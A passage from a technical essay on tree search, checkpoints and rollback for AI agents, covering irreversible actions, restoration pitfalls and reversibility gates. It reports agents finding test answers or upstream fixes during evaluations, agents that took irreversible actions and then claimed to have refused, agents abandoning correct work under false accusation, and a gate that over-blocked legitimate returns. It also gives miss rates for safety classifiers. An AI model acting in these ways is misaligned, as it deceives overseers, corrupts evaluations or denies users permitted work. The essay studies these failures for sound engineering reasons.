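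Logins also expire. If a service ends a session at 10:30, restoring the browser to its 10:00 state doesn't renew the login, even if the clock inside the restored machine shows 10:00. Xu and colleagues add that restoring a checkpoint can break a live network connection. The two ends number the data they exchange, and the server's numbering has advanced since the checkpoint.

Stock can run out while the agent compares options. Suppose a hotel has one room left, and buyers arrive at random at an average rate of one every two hours. The chance that the room is still free after t hours is

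e^(−t/2)

Gu and colleagues' agents averaged 88 seconds on shopping tasks without search and 786 seconds with tree search. That increase in time would raise the risk of losing the room from about 1% to about 10%, so the search would have to improve the choice enough to justify the added risk.

ICANN's Security and Stability Advisory Committee found similar competition for domain names. The longer a buyer waits after checking a name, the more likely someone else is to try to register it. The committee investigated 120 complaints from people who suspected that someone had seen their lookup and taken the name. In a quarter of the cases, it found that other parties had their own interest in the name.

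Delays also distort the search's comparisons. If the agent checks one flight at 10:00 and another at 10:13, the judge compares prices from different moments, even though both branches started from the same checkpoint. Running the branches in parallel reduces this problem but sends the airline more requests at once. The agent can check the price again before it commits, but it then learns only whether that offer is still available.

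### What others learn from a discarded branch

Anyone who received information from a discarded branch still has it after the rollback. Suppose an agent asks for help on a public forum and posts a log containing a secret key. The harness can delete the post and the operator can replace the key, but neither undoes anything a reader did with the key in the meantime.

An agent can also reveal its intentions just by browsing. *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2025) examined what an internet provider or company firewall could infer from the sites an agent visits and the timing, without seeing page contents. The agents in the study visited 70–140 domains per question. From these traces, a model recovered over 73% of the prompts' functional and domain knowledge, roughly what the user wanted and in which field. With traces from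 several sessions, it inferred up to 19 of 32 personal traits.

Many of the visits added nothing to the agent's final report but still gave the observer more information. Pages that a search opens on branches it later discards would do the same. Jeong and colleagues assumed that the user had no VPN or similar protection. Their defenses, such as adding decoy questions or visiting fewer distinctive sites, made the attack 29% less effective on average, but much of the leak remained.

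An observer might act on what it learns. ICANN SSAC's *SSAC Advisory on Domain Name Front Running* (2007) considers the possibility that someone sees a domain name lookup and registers the name first. It compares this to front running in stock markets, where a trader uses advance knowledge of another person's order. Lookups could reveal interest in a name, but the committee found no good evidence in any of the 120 complaints that anyone had exploited it.

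### What the agent learns from a discarded branch

The agent's knowledge also survives a rollback, and that is normally the purpose of the search. Learning that the library upgrade breaks the basket page helps only if the agent still remembers it when it tries the next repair. Keeping what it learned is unfair when a branch reveals something the agent shouldn't know before it commits, such as the rival bids in a sealed-bid auction.

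Gamblers have exploited this on EOSIO, a blockchain platform that runs small programs called smart contracts. He, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Security Analysis of EOSIO Smart Contracts*, describe how it works in a vulnerable game:

1. The player places a bet.
2. The game draws a number and pays out any prize within the same transaction.
3. The player's program checks its balance before the transaction ends.
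4. If the balance has fallen, the program deliberately causes an error. The platform then reverses the whole transaction, including the bet, and the player tries again.

Suppose a 1-token bet has a 1% chance of paying 98 tokens. Without rollback, a player loses 0.02 tokens per bet on average. A player who can roll back losing bets needs 100 attempts on average to win and ends up 97 tokens ahead. Each rollback works as designed and restores the lost token, but it doesn't erase the player's knowledge of the result.

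Some games responded by taking the bet in one transaction and revealing the result in another. *A Survey on EOSIO Systems Security* (2022) describes an attack that got around this when a game used the same random seed for bets placed close together. An attacker could use the outcome of a bet that the platform was going to discard to learn that a second account's bet would win. In December 2018, an attacker used this method to take more than 3,000 EOS, the platform's currency, from the game LuckyMe at no cost. This was a version of the output commit problem, because the games revealed a result while the player could still withdraw the bet.

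Erasing the agent's memory doesn't fully remove the advantage. Zhai and colleagues note that a system can always cut an agent's context back to an earlier point. But suppose an agent bids $100, $110 and $120 on three branches, opens the rival bids on each, and keeps the branch with its lowest winning bid. Even if the agent's context is then erased, that bid still depends on what the rivals offered. The operator would also have to discard the scores and the chosen branch, then start again with an agent that hasn't seen the bids.

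An agent that found a test's answer key on one branch could gain the same kind of advantage, even if no one intended it. Koh and colleagues' search solved more tasks when they deliberately gave its judge the true results.

Agents do sometimes find answers. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the US standards agency NIST, reported several cases in late 2025. GPT-5 found solutions to security puzzles online and submitted the secret strings in them. OpenAI's o3 was supposed to fix a software bug, but it downloaded a newer version of the library and read how the developers had fixed it. Such successes were rare, and CAISI found o3 doing this in two of 498 tasks and none of the other models it checked doing it at all. These agents weren't using tree search, but tree search would make each discovery more valuable because one branch could find the answer and another could submit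 it.

### What others should see before the commit

Other people and agents may be working on the shop during the search, so the system also needs a rule for which changes they can see. Xu and colleagues describe a cautious design, in which others see only committed changes, and an open one, in which agents can build on each other's tentative branches.

Hiding tentative changes stops others from relying on them before they are final, but it can lead to merge conflicts. While one agent patches the payment code, another may rewrite the same code to accept gift cards. Neither can see the other's work, so whichever commits second has to reconcile the two versions. The longer the search takes, the more likely such a conflict becomes. Wang and Zheng plan to add merging to BranchFS, which so far keeps only the winning branch. Limited stock is even harder to handle, because agents working in two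 hidden branches may each promise the last kettle to a different customer.

Agents can coordinate if they see each other's tentative changes, but the number of combinations grows quickly. If the first agent has three tentative repairs open and the second tries three gift-card designs on each, there are nine combinations. A third agent with three options raises the number to 27. Once the first agent commits one repair, 18 of the 27 are ruled out. If the second agent has already ordered printed gift cards to match one of those 18, money has been spent on an order that depended on a discarded repair.

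Strom and Yemini's dependency tracking suggests a compromise. It lets machines act on messages whose origin isn't yet recoverable and delays only output to the outside world. Similarly, the second agent could build on a tentative repair as long as its own work stayed tentative and its gift card order waited until both branches had committed. If the first agent discarded the repair, the tracked dependencies would identify which of the second agent's work to discard too.

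Rollback works only for participants that the system can restore. A colleague who sees a tentative price may quote it to a customer by phone. It is therefore safer to tell people that an agent is changing the checkout without showing them its provisional results. The notice still warns them about possible conflicts, and they can't pass on a result that is later rolled back.

### How much isolation can solve

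Advocates of isolation would avoid most of these problems by searching in a sandbox with no outside connection. There, the agent can't email customers, use up a service's allowance or reveal which sites it visits, but it can still learn a lot from the machine itself. On Terminal-Bench, whose tasks run in containers, Xu and colleagues found that disabling exploration cut accuracy from 30.6% to 3.4%.

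Prices and stock can still change during the search, however, because isolation doesn't stop time. Isolation also doesn't hide an answer already inside the sandbox. CAISI's agents found one puzzle's solution in a configuration file that someone had left there by accident, and Claude Opus 4 looked at later versions of a project's code in its stored history.

The larger drawback is that an agent in a sealed sandbox can't get information that exists only outside it. CAISI gave its agents internet access so they could install the software their tasks required, and o3 used that access to look up the fix. Cutting the connection would have prevented both. A local store of packages that predate the fix would allow the installation without revealing the answer, but someone has to know which packages the agent will need. A research agent could not work in a sealed sandbox, because its whole task is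 to find outside information.

A sealed copy of the web shop would need a fake payment service, and its replies would be guesses at what the real service returns. If the fake service returned the old, short reference numbers, the checkout would work before the agent had repaired anything, and all three repairs would appear to succeed.

The operator could instead make one real payment before the search, save the company's reply and give it to every branch. The shop would pay one processing fee instead of one per branch, and the tests would use a real number. Elnozahy and colleagues describe a similar practice in crash recovery, where systems save each incoming message because the outside world may not be able to send it again. But if the upgraded library sends the payment company a different request, the saved reply won't apply, and the agent can learn the response only by sending that request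 too.

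## Can an agent recognise an irreversible action beforehand?

If a search could identify every irreversible action in advance, it could try everything else freely and hold the irreversible actions back until the commit. Searching the real environment would then be safe, and world models would mainly save time. But if the search misses one, such as sending an email to a customer, restoring a checkpoint can't undo it. The case for searching a real environment outside a sealed sandbox therefore depends on how often a detector of irreversible actions is wrong.

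### The definition from planning

Automated planning, in which a program works out a sequence of actions from explicit rules, has an exact definition of reversibility. A state is the set of facts that are true, and each action makes some facts true and others false. Faber, Morak and Chrpa (2021), in *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming*, call an action a reversible over a set of states S if one sequence of further actions, π, works for every state s in S where the agent can perform a:

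π(a(s)) = s

Performing a and then π leads back to exactly the state before a. Whether an action is reversible can depend on S. For example, widening the web shop's column is reversible over the states in which no order uses the extra room, but not over all states.

The definition also explains why undoing a change often requires a saved copy. Suppose an action sets an order's delivery method to "express", whatever it was before. An order that began as "standard" and one that began as "collection" now look the same, so no single sequence of actions can return both to their earlier states. A saved copy records which value to restore for each order.

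Checking whether an action can be reversed is hard even for a program that knows all the rules of its environment, which an agent on an unfamiliar website does not. Faber and colleagues note that deciding whether an action has a reasonably short reverse sequence that works from every state is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in all cases.

### Why reversibility comes in degrees

An action may be reversible only at a high cost. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) therefore considers how much it costs to undo an action. In its example of a shopping agent, most actions cost 1 and returning an item costs 10. Undoing "add to cart" costs 1. If the agent places an order and the item ships, restoring the cart means returning the item (10), searching for it again (1) and adding it again (1), for a total of 12. But the item may sell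 out before the agent adds it, and the agent then has to search and try again, so the total is at least 12 and has no upper limit.

Researchers classified 1,871 actions from standard planning problems. For 383, their tests found a guaranteed way back to the previous state with limited effort. For another 506, they found a way back that eventually succeeds but may take any amount of effort. They proved 158 irreversible, and 813 remained undecided. A cautious gate that allows only the first group would permit about 20% of the actions. A lenient gate that blocks only the proven irreversible ones would permit 92%, including all 813 undecided actions. These problems come with complete rules, so a detector for real software will probably leave more actions undecided.

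Reversibility also depends on time and other people. A hotel booking with free cancellation until Friday is harder to undo on Saturday. Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration: someone has recorded the full earlier state, the agent can write it back without another person's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. An agent that removes a colleague's access may still need an administrator to restore it, even if the agent has a record of the old permissions.

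### The same action in different situations

A tool's name often doesn't settle whether the system can undo a particular use of it.

| Action | Situation | Can the system undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Delete `orders.csv` | The system has just saved the container that holds it | Yes |
| Delete `orders.csv` | The only backup is from last night, and a colleague has edited the file since | Partly; the edits are lost |
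| Delete `orders.csv` | It was the only copy | No |
| Email a report | To the agent's own mailbox | Yes, by deleting the message |
| Email a report | To a mailing list | No; a correction can follow |

The first three rows use the same command, so a detector has to check for a current backup to tell them apart. The email call shows the recipient, but an address such as `updates@` could belong to one person or forward to 400 people. Even the agent's own mailbox may have a rule that forwards reports to an accountant.

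Waghmare and Sufi found a real case of this in Git, the version control system. Their tool registry listed commits as restorable, and the documented undo did restore the project after an ordinary commit. But when the commit completed a merge, the same undo lost Git's record that a merge had been in progress.

### Declaring a class for each tool

In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi assign a class to each of 536 tools on 20 servers that agents reach through MCP, the common tool interface:

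- **R0:** the tool changes nothing (333 tools).
- **R1:** the system can restore the earlier state exactly (31).
- **R2:** a further action can offset the change at a known, limited cost (18).
- **R3:** recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort (39).
- **R4:** the effect is irreversible (115).

Rules can adjust a call's class based on its arguments, and an unknown tool counts as R4 unless its maker's description of it is trustworthy. By default, the gate prompts a person before any R2, R3 or R4 action.

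The classifier gave the expected answer in all 738 checks, but those answers came from its own rules, so the checks show only that the program works. A better test of the labels is a review by Sufi, who rated 148 of the tools with the help of AI suggestions and agreed with the registry on 75. Sufi rated 36 of the 65 tools that the gate lets through as needing approval, and two of the 83 that it stops as safe to let through. The registry therefore seems to err mostly by letting through tools that need approval, which is the more dangerous mistake. Agreement was worst for R1, the class that a search would most need to rely on, where Sufi agreed on one tool out of 31 and rated the other 30 as harder to undo.

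These aren't true error rates, because the sample deliberately included every R1 tool and one coauthor's ratings aren't an independent answer key. Some disagreements were also about the definition, such as whether a possible notification to an outsider counts.

Waghmare and Sufi also applied the gate to 2,158 recorded agent runs. It would have stopped the harmful action in all 29 attacks where they could identify one, compared with 18 for a simple rule that requires approval before every write. All 11 extra cases depended on treating web page requests as possible leaks. In 1,209 ordinary runs, the gate would have required approval 1,904 times, on about 22% of calls, which is nearly the same as the simple rule's 1,895.

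### Scoring the way back

POLAR, by Kang and colleagues, works out a possible way back before each call that changes something. A person first writes down how an application's tools relate to one another. One tool may exactly reverse another, reverse it only while some condition holds, or offset it at a loss. POLAR looks for a sequence of reverse steps and scores each step from 0 to 1. An exact reversal scores w, the author's confidence in the relation, and an offsetting step scores

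w · (1 − loss)

A call that permanently uses something up or has an effect outside the system scores 0. The overall score is the lowest individual score, so nine easy steps can't offset an impossible one. The gate refuses anything that scores below 0.80. If w is 0.9, a cancellation that loses 10% scores 0.81 and passes, while one that loses 20% scores 0.72 and fails.

Kang and colleagues tested six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecom company, with 150 attempts for each combination of model and company. POLAR raised the average task score in 8 of the 18 combinations. With the airline, four of the six models gained 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the shop, scores fell for five of the six, and the open model gpt-oss-120B dropped from 0.455 to 0.213. POLAR had blocked that model's attempts to return delivered items 150 times because a return has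 an outside effect, even though a return may be what the customer asked for.

Nobody labelled POLAR's 1,745 refusals as right or wrong, and the task score doesn't measure harm, so it is unknown how often POLAR erred in either direction. One comparison suggests that recognising irreversible actions added little. Kang and colleagues ran a version that accepted only exact reversals. The airline's tools had none, so that version refused almost every change. It gained 0.087, about the same as the full version's 0.080 in that test. Much of POLAR's benefit may therefore come from stopping weak models from changing bookings at all.

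### Classes defined by algebra

In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai and colleagues sort actions into four classes by what happens when one action follows another. An idempotent action, in their usage, changes nothing outside the agent. A reversible action has an exact inverse, so performing both leaves the world as it was. A compensable action has no exact inverse but does have an acceptable offset, and an irreversible action has neither an inverse nor an offset.

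They tested how useful these classes are when a user changes a request partway through a task. Their system goes back only as far as the earliest action that conflicts with the new request. They compared it with several alternatives in 1,008 runs across three simulated tasks of 12 to 15 steps. Its results scored 3.07 out of 5, against 3.17 for undoing everything and starting over, and it discarded an average of 0.78 completed steps instead of 11.41. The classes are valuable when they are correct, but the researchers labelled every tool in advance, so the experiment doesn't measure how often an agent would get them wrong.

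Their examples show that actions would be hard to label. They list creating and deleting a file as a reversible pair, but deleting unique data without a backup as irreversible. They also call an email compensable because the agent can send a correction, whereas Waghmare and Sufi classify delivery to outsiders as irreversible. A detector could therefore understand the email and still label it correctly under one scheme and incorrectly under the other.

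| Approach | Tested on | Irreversible actions missed | Harmless actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waghmare and Sufi's declared classes | 148 reviewed tools, 2,158 recorded runs | No true rate; reviewer wanted approval for 36 of 65 tools let through | No true rate; reviewer would let through 2 of 83 tools stopped |
| POLAR's scores | 18 combinations of model and service, 150 attempts each | Not measured | Not measured |
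| Zhai and colleagues' algebraic classes | 1,008 runs with classes given | Not tested | Not tested |

### A detector with measured errors

The clearest error rates come from a related problem, detecting dangerous actions that the user hasn't authorized. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that blocks such actions, including irreversible ones, in the company's coding agent. A quick first stage blocks anything suspicious, and a slower second stage rechecks what the first blocked.

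| Version | Dangerous actions missed (52 real cases) | Ordinary calls blocked (10,000 real calls) |
|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 6.6% | 8.5% |
| Both stages | 17% | 0.4% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly determined that the user had agreed to it. The classifier may therefore recognize irreversible actions better than the 17% miss rate suggests, although the sample has only 52 cases.

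Later versions of the classifier check the context as well as the command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the classifier checks whether a project has unsaved work before the agent runs a Git command that could discard it, and whether code is going to a public or private repository.

Asking a person for approval is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one permission request per session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. People may be more careful with their own projects, since the testers had no work at stake. Even so, if a search asked for approval on every branch, people would probably not check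 the requests carefully.

*Magentic-UI* (2025) reduces the number of judgments by having developers mark each kind of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. A person approves "always" actions, such as uploading a file, and a model decides which "maybe" actions, such as clicking a button, need approval. The check has to happen outside the agent and before the action, because *AgentAbstain* (2026) found that some agents performed an irreversible action and then claimed to have refused.

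### What each kind of error costs

Suppose a detector misses 2% of irreversible actions and a search tries 50 of them. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

The table repeats the calculation for other miss rates, including the two from Anthropic's first tests.

| Irreversible actions missed | Chance of at least one miss in 5 tries | In 50 tries |
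|---|---|---|
| 17% | 61% | over 99.9% |
| 6.6% | 29% | 97% |
| 2% | 10% | 64% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 5% |

A detector that is good enough for an agent working straight through a task may therefore be far too weak for a search. But misses are often not independent. If all 50 tries send the same email on different branches, a detector that classifies them identically will stop all of them or none. The chance of any failure then falls to 2%, but a failure sends 50 emails, so the expected number sent is still one.

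False alarms also add up over a series of actions. If a solution takes 20 harmless actions and the detector wrongly blocks 8.5% of such actions, the chance that it blocks none of them is only 17% (0.915²⁰). At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, the chance is 92%. A blocked path doesn't always prevent a solution, and Anthropic reports that its agent usually finds another way after a false alarm. False alarms can still be common in practice, since only about 37% of the actions that WebOperator flagged in advance later showed signs of a lasting change.

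The right balance depends on the stakes. If p is the chance that an action does irreversible harm, H is the cost of that harm and B is the cost of losing the branch, the gate should block the action when

p · H > (1 − p) · B

The gate should block any action with more than a 1% chance of causing a harm 99 times as bad as losing the branch. If the harm is only as bad as losing the branch, the cutoff is 50%.

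### Does a strict gate remove the best branches?

People who favor searching in the real environment can object that a strict gate blocks the actions the agent would learn most from, such as the web shop's test payment. POLAR's refusals of customers' returns show a similar problem, because the blocked action may have been the task itself.

The objection applies only when the agent needs the reply to an action, so it doesn't cover the final email. It also doesn't justify repeating an irreversible action on every branch if all the branches can use one saved reply.

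A gate can also delay an action without removing it from the search. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) studied agents that undo correct work when a user falsely accuses them of a mistake. A gate that held back destructive calls until the agent cited evidence or the user confirmed a second time reduced these reversals by about 72%. A search could apply the same rule by requiring the agent to explain, before an irreversible action, why a reversible test can't provide the answer, although the agents in this study weren't comparing branches.

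The system can also avoid most of the recognition problem by checking where an action takes effect. If a command can change only a fully saved container with no outside connection, the system can restore that container without knowing what the command does. The detector then has to classify only the calls that leave the container. In the web shop, these are the column change, the test orders, the payment requests and the email, which are few enough for a person to read them all before the search starts.

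## Does work after a rollback go on correctly?

Even if a search undoes only actions that can be undone, its work after a rollback can still go wrong. The services the restored machine was connected to have kept running since the checkpoint, its clock may be wrong, and other copies of it may be running. Depending on how much the system restores, the agent's context may also not match the machine's state.

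### What 12 systems restore

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, sorted 12 systems by the main kind of state that each one brings back.

| State restored | Systems |
|---|---|
| Conversation and workflow progress | LangGraph, CrewAI, LlamaIndex Workflows, Google ADK, Microsoft Agent Framework |
| Project files | Hermes, Cline, Gemini CLI, Claude Code |
| Files, memory and running processes | E2B, Crab, DeltaBox |

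LangGraph saves the conversation and the agent's position in a workflow. When it resumes from a checkpoint, it reruns every later step, including calls to outside tools, but does not restore the project's files. Hermes restores the files from whichever checkpoint the user picks, but removes only the latest turn of the conversation. If the user goes back five turns, the conversation still describes edits that were undone. Cline lets the user restore the files, the task history or both, so either one can end up out of step with the other. None of the 12 restores outside services.

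### Dead connections and a clock that jumps

A snapshot of a whole machine captures only that machine's end of each open network connection. AWS's *Working with snapshots* therefore advises developers to check connections after a restore and reopen them where necessary. Suppose the system takes a checkpoint while the web shop's server is connected to the hosted orders database, then restores it ten minutes later. The server's memory still lists the connection as open, but the database may have closed it. If so, the next test order fails, and the agent may blame the repair it is testing. The harness can prevent this by making the server reconnect before the agent acts.

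A fork makes this worse, because each copy starts with a record of the same connection. The connection is meant for one client, so at most one copy can keep using it.

The clock needs similar attention. A virtual machine usually works out the time by counting the ticks of a processor counter. UAPI Group's *UAPI.13 VMClock*, a specification for virtual machines, gives the formula

time = T₁ + P · (C − C₁)

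Here T₁ is a reference time, C₁ is the counter's reading at that time, C is its current reading, and P is the length of one tick. Suppose the system saves the machine at 10:00 and restores it at 10:12, and the counter continues from its saved value. With the saved reference time, the formula gives 10:00. VMClock lets the host computer supply a new reference, so the formula gives 10:12. The host can also supply a marker, which signals that the machine should discard any of its own clock corrections.

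Either result can mislead the agent. If the clock stays at 10:00, a new test order gets an earlier timestamp than orders that customers placed during the search. If the clock jumps to 10:12, timers can run out all at once, and a test with a five-minute limit may fail after running for a few seconds. A patch on the Linux kernel mailing list describes this kind of jump as the typical effect of loading a snapshot. The correct time is still better because outside services use it too, but if a test times out just after a restore, the harness should rerun it before the judge scores it.

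Each restore brings back the logins saved in the checkpoint, even if they have expired and the agent has since signed in again. If a login page then appears instead of the payment dashboard, the judge may give a good branch a low score. The harness can avoid this by renewing logins after each restore.

### Copies that draw the same random numbers

Programs use random numbers to create identifiers and secret keys that should be unique. A computer produces these numbers from an internal state, which a snapshot saves, so machines restored from the same snapshot can produce the same numbers. *Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* (2021) describes this as a general problem for services that start many virtual machines from one snapshot.

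In the web shop, the checkout might attach a random identifier to each payment request so that the payment company can recognize a repeat. The agent forks the container into three copies and tries a different repair in each. If all three copies generate the same identifier, the company may process only the first request and send the same reply to the other two. Those two repairs would then appear to have completed payments that were never processed.

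Ristenpart and Yilek's *When Good Randomness Goes Bad* (2010) was the first paper to show that reusing snapshots can break encryption in this way. It left open whether asking the operating system for fresh random numbers after the restore would make a program safe. *Not-So-Random Numbers in Virtualized Linux and the Whirlwind RNG*, by Everspaugh, Zhai and colleagues, showed that it wouldn't, at least on the version of Linux they tested.

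That version gathered unpredictable details, such as the exact timing of disk activity, in one pool and used a second pool to supply random numbers to programs. It moved data from the first pool to the second only when it estimated that the first held at least 192 bits of unpredictability. If the first pool was low at the time of the snapshot, the output after a restore depended only on the saved state. In that situation, every snapshot the researchers tested produced repeated numbers throughout the 30-second experiment.

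In the next test, restored machines created private encryption keys. When a standard protection that shuffles memory addresses was off, 23 of 30 snapshots produced the same private key both times they were restored. With the protection on, only one of 27 snapshots repeated part of a key, but that part is enough to work out the rest.

The fix is to tell the machine that someone has restored or copied it. UAPI Group's *UAPI.14 VMGenID* specifies a random 128-bit number that the host changes after every restore or clone, but not after an ordinary pause or reboot. Linux now mixes this number into its random state. Chalios (2022) pointed out that this protects only the kernel's own generator, while other generators and existing identifiers stay the same in every clone. *#snapsafety* (2024), a talk at the open-source conference FOSDEM, describes the kernel's notification as "slightly racy", meaning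 that a program may draw a number before the kernel has reacted. AWS tells developers to create unique values only after a copy has started, to take random numbers from the kernel, and to use AWS's modified version of OpenSSL, a common encryption library.

These measures don't fully cover the faster forks that search systems use. DeltaBox copies processes inside one running virtual machine, so the kernel's random number generator doesn't repeat its output. But if a program keeps a generator in its own memory, the fork copies that generator too, and the machine's number doesn't change to signal the copy. The harness would have to restart the program or give it a new random state.

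### Requests that look new to the server

Copied random state can make different requests look identical to the server. A language model can also repeat a request in a different form, so the server treats it as new and carries it out twice.

Services usually guard against repeats with a request identifier, which works like this for a bank transfer:

1. The program creates an identifier and saves it.
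2. It sends the transfer with the identifier, and the bank carries out the transfer and records the identifier.
3. The program crashes before it gets the reply. After restarting, it sends the same request again.
4. The bank finds the identifier in its records and returns the earlier result without paying again.

*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains why this fails for agents. In its example, an agent transfers $500 to Bob and then crashes, and the framework restores it to a checkpoint from before the transfer. The model writes the request again with a new identifier, so Bob receives $1,000 in total. Setting the model to always choose the most likely text doesn't reliably prevent this, because small rounding differences in the hardware can change what it writes.

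A conventional program would make the same mistake if it were restored to a point before it created the identifier. Its developers can prevent this by saving the identifier where a restore won't change it, or by deriving it from the order number. They have no such stable identifier to rely on when a model composes each request from scratch.

The test ran Claude Code with the open model Qwen3-32B against a simulated bank that rejected repeated identifiers. The agent made a duplicate transfer in 10 of 10 runs with a restore and in 0 of 10 without one. That difference is too large to be chance, but with so few runs, the true rate after a restore could be as low as about 74% (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 5%). The checkpoint always came just before the transfer, which is the worst place for it, but a search has good reason to put checkpoints before important actions.

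Zheng and colleagues also surveyed 12 agent frameworks, a different set from the 12 systems above, and found reports of repeated or leftover effects in all of them. CrewAI users reported repeated emails, and n8n users reported repeated charges. None of the frameworks guaranteed that a tool call would take effect exactly once. The survey counts complaints, so it doesn't show how often the problem occurs, and some complaints concern ordinary bugs unrelated to checkpoints. A restored agent may also get back a single-use approval it has already used, so the service that accepts approvals has to keep its own record of which ones have been used.

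Their proposed remedy, ACRFence, would keep a record, outside the agent, of every irreversible call. After a restore, a second model would compare each new call with the record, ignoring details that naturally vary, such as identifiers and times. If the agent repeated a transfer, it would get the recorded reply and no money would move. If the recipient had changed, ACRFence would block the call until someone declared it a new branch. The researchers hadn't yet built ACRFence, and they acknowledge that the second model could misjudge a call, for example when a customer intends to send Bob $500 twice.

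A simpler but partial fix would be to have the harness create the identifiers. It could compute each one from the task, the recipient and the amount, so that a rewritten request for the same transfer gets the same identifier. This wouldn't help if the model worded the recipient or the amount differently. It also works only with services that accept identifiers, and email usually doesn't offer this protection.

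### Keeping the winning branch or repeating it

Once the search has picked a winning branch, the system can commit it either by keeping that branch, with its files and processes as they are, or by discarding every copy and repeating the winning actions in the real environment. The results can differ a lot when an action doesn't always work.

Suppose that after the library upgrade, the shop's server starts properly only half the time. If the agent tries the upgrade on five branches and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

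1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 97%

If the system keeps the successful branch, it keeps the server that started successfully. If it instead repeats the upgrade on the real server, the upgrade succeeds only 50% of the time, however many branches the system tried before. The table gives the same comparison for other success rates.

| Chance that one try works | Search five times and keep the success | Search five times, then repeat the plan once |
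|---|---|---|
| 20% | 67% | 20% at most |
| 50% | 97% | 50% at most |
| 90% | over 99.9% | 90% at most |

The values in the last column are marked "at most" because the agent won't repeat a plan that never worked in the search. The values in the middle column are correct only if the tries are independent. If the fork copies the random generator that decides the outcome, all five branches may succeed or fail together, in which case four of the five tries are wasted.

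Repeating a plan also changes which plan is best. Suppose a judge scores the upgrade 1.0 when the server starts and 0 when it doesn't, and always scores the wider column 0.9. After five tries, the upgrade will almost certainly have scored 1.0 at least once. A search that ranks actions by their best result, as Agent Alpha does, will choose the upgrade. That is the right choice if the system keeps the branch that scored 1.0. If it has to repeat the plan, the upgrade averages only 0.5, so the column is better.

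In the web shop, the system has to repeat the plan, because keeping the branch would lose the orders that customers placed during the search. It also has to repeat the plan for most remote state, because few outside services offer branches. Keeping the branch suits work whose whole result is in files the operator controls, such as a finished report or a trained model.

An agent that has to repeat its plan can first test how reliable the plan is by running it several more times from the same checkpoint. An upgrade that works half the time would pass all five of five more runs only 3% of the time, while one that works 90% of the time would pass them all 59% of the time. The test therefore removes bad plans but also rejects many fairly good ones.

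It also helps to redo as little of the branch's work as possible. If the agent wrote a patch on the winning branch, the harness can copy the patch file to the real server, which is safer than asking the model to write it again. If the agent installed the newest release of a library, the harness can install the exact version that passed. The agent should then test the real checkout again, since success on the branch doesn't show that the repeated steps worked.

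### What the agent should remember

When the search abandons a branch, the system has to decide whether to keep that branch in the agent's context. Suppose the library upgrade breaks the basket page and the system rolls back. If it erases the branch, the model has the same context as before and may well upgrade the library again. If it keeps the full history without comment, the context still shows the new library as installed, and the model may start patching the basket page to suit it. Planarian keeps the history and adds a note about the restored state and the earlier attempts.

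*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) restores the context as well as the project's files. It saves both each time the model makes a decision. When the agent is stuck, it can ask for a list of up to 80 earlier points, pick one, and write a note about what it tried and what to do differently. The system then restores the files and context from that point and adds the notes from all abandoned attempts, but nothing else from them. It takes the results of earlier steps from a log instead of running them again, so an email sent before the checkpoint doesn't go out twice.

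They tested it on MettleBench, their own set of 82 engineering tasks. Each task has 5 to 12 requirements, and after a failed submission the agent learns only the first requirement it hasn't met. A run ends in failure after five submissions in a row fail on the same requirement. The table shows the share of tasks solved, averaged over three runs.

| Strategy | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
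| Carry on from the current state | 62.2% | 33.7% |
| Carry on, with a safety model checking each action | 34.1% | 36.2% |
| Start over, with notes on earlier attempts | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| AgentRewind | 87.8% | 51.2% |

One task shows why rolling back partway can work better than starting over or carrying on. The agent had to repair a software library and then catalog a set of images, six of which were deliberately broken test files that it had to leave alone. It ran the catalog program with the wrong setting, which overwrote all six. The agent that carried on made new broken files, but they didn't match the originals. The agent that started over got the originals back but lost its repairs each time, and failed in all 26 new attempts. With AgentRewind, the agent returned to the moment before it ran the program, kept the repairs, and used the right setting because it had a note about the wrong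 one.

Zhuang and colleagues then removed one part of the system at a time, using GPT-5.4.

| What happens when the agent goes back | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Files and context restored, note added | 87.8% |
| Files restored and note added, old context kept | 65.9% |
| Files and context restored, no note | 51.2% |
| Context restored and note added, files left as they are | 43.9% |

The two lowest results, from the agent that forgot its failed attempt and the agent whose files didn't match its context, are worse than the 62.2% for an agent that never goes back. Keeping the old context did less damage, but that agent also had the note telling it that the attempt had failed, so the test doesn't show the effect of leaving the history unmarked.

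The advantage was smaller on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where AgentRewind solved 83.1% of tasks, compared with 78.7% for carrying on, a difference of four tasks. MettleBench probably favors going back, because all the requirements of a task depend on the same files, so work on one can spoil another, and the tasks often involve commands that their own tools can't undo. The agent also learns when a submission has failed and why, which seldom happens in real work. AgentRewind restores only files in the project folder, so it would leave the shop's server running the wrong library. DeltaBox is meant to prevent this by restoring files and processes together.

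### Choosing when to go back and what to carry over

AgentRewind relies on the agent to notice that it is stuck. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, add regular reviews by a separate call to the same model. Their method, Rollback-Induced Reflection (RIR), starts a review when the agent asks for one or when a set number of steps has passed. If the reviewer lets the agent continue, it also rates from 0 to 1 how urgently the attempt needs another look. The number of steps until the next review is

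L = L_min + (1 − ρ) · (L_max − L_min)

where ρ is the urgency. With the default limits of 4 and 8 steps, an urgency of 0.75 leads to another review after 5 steps.

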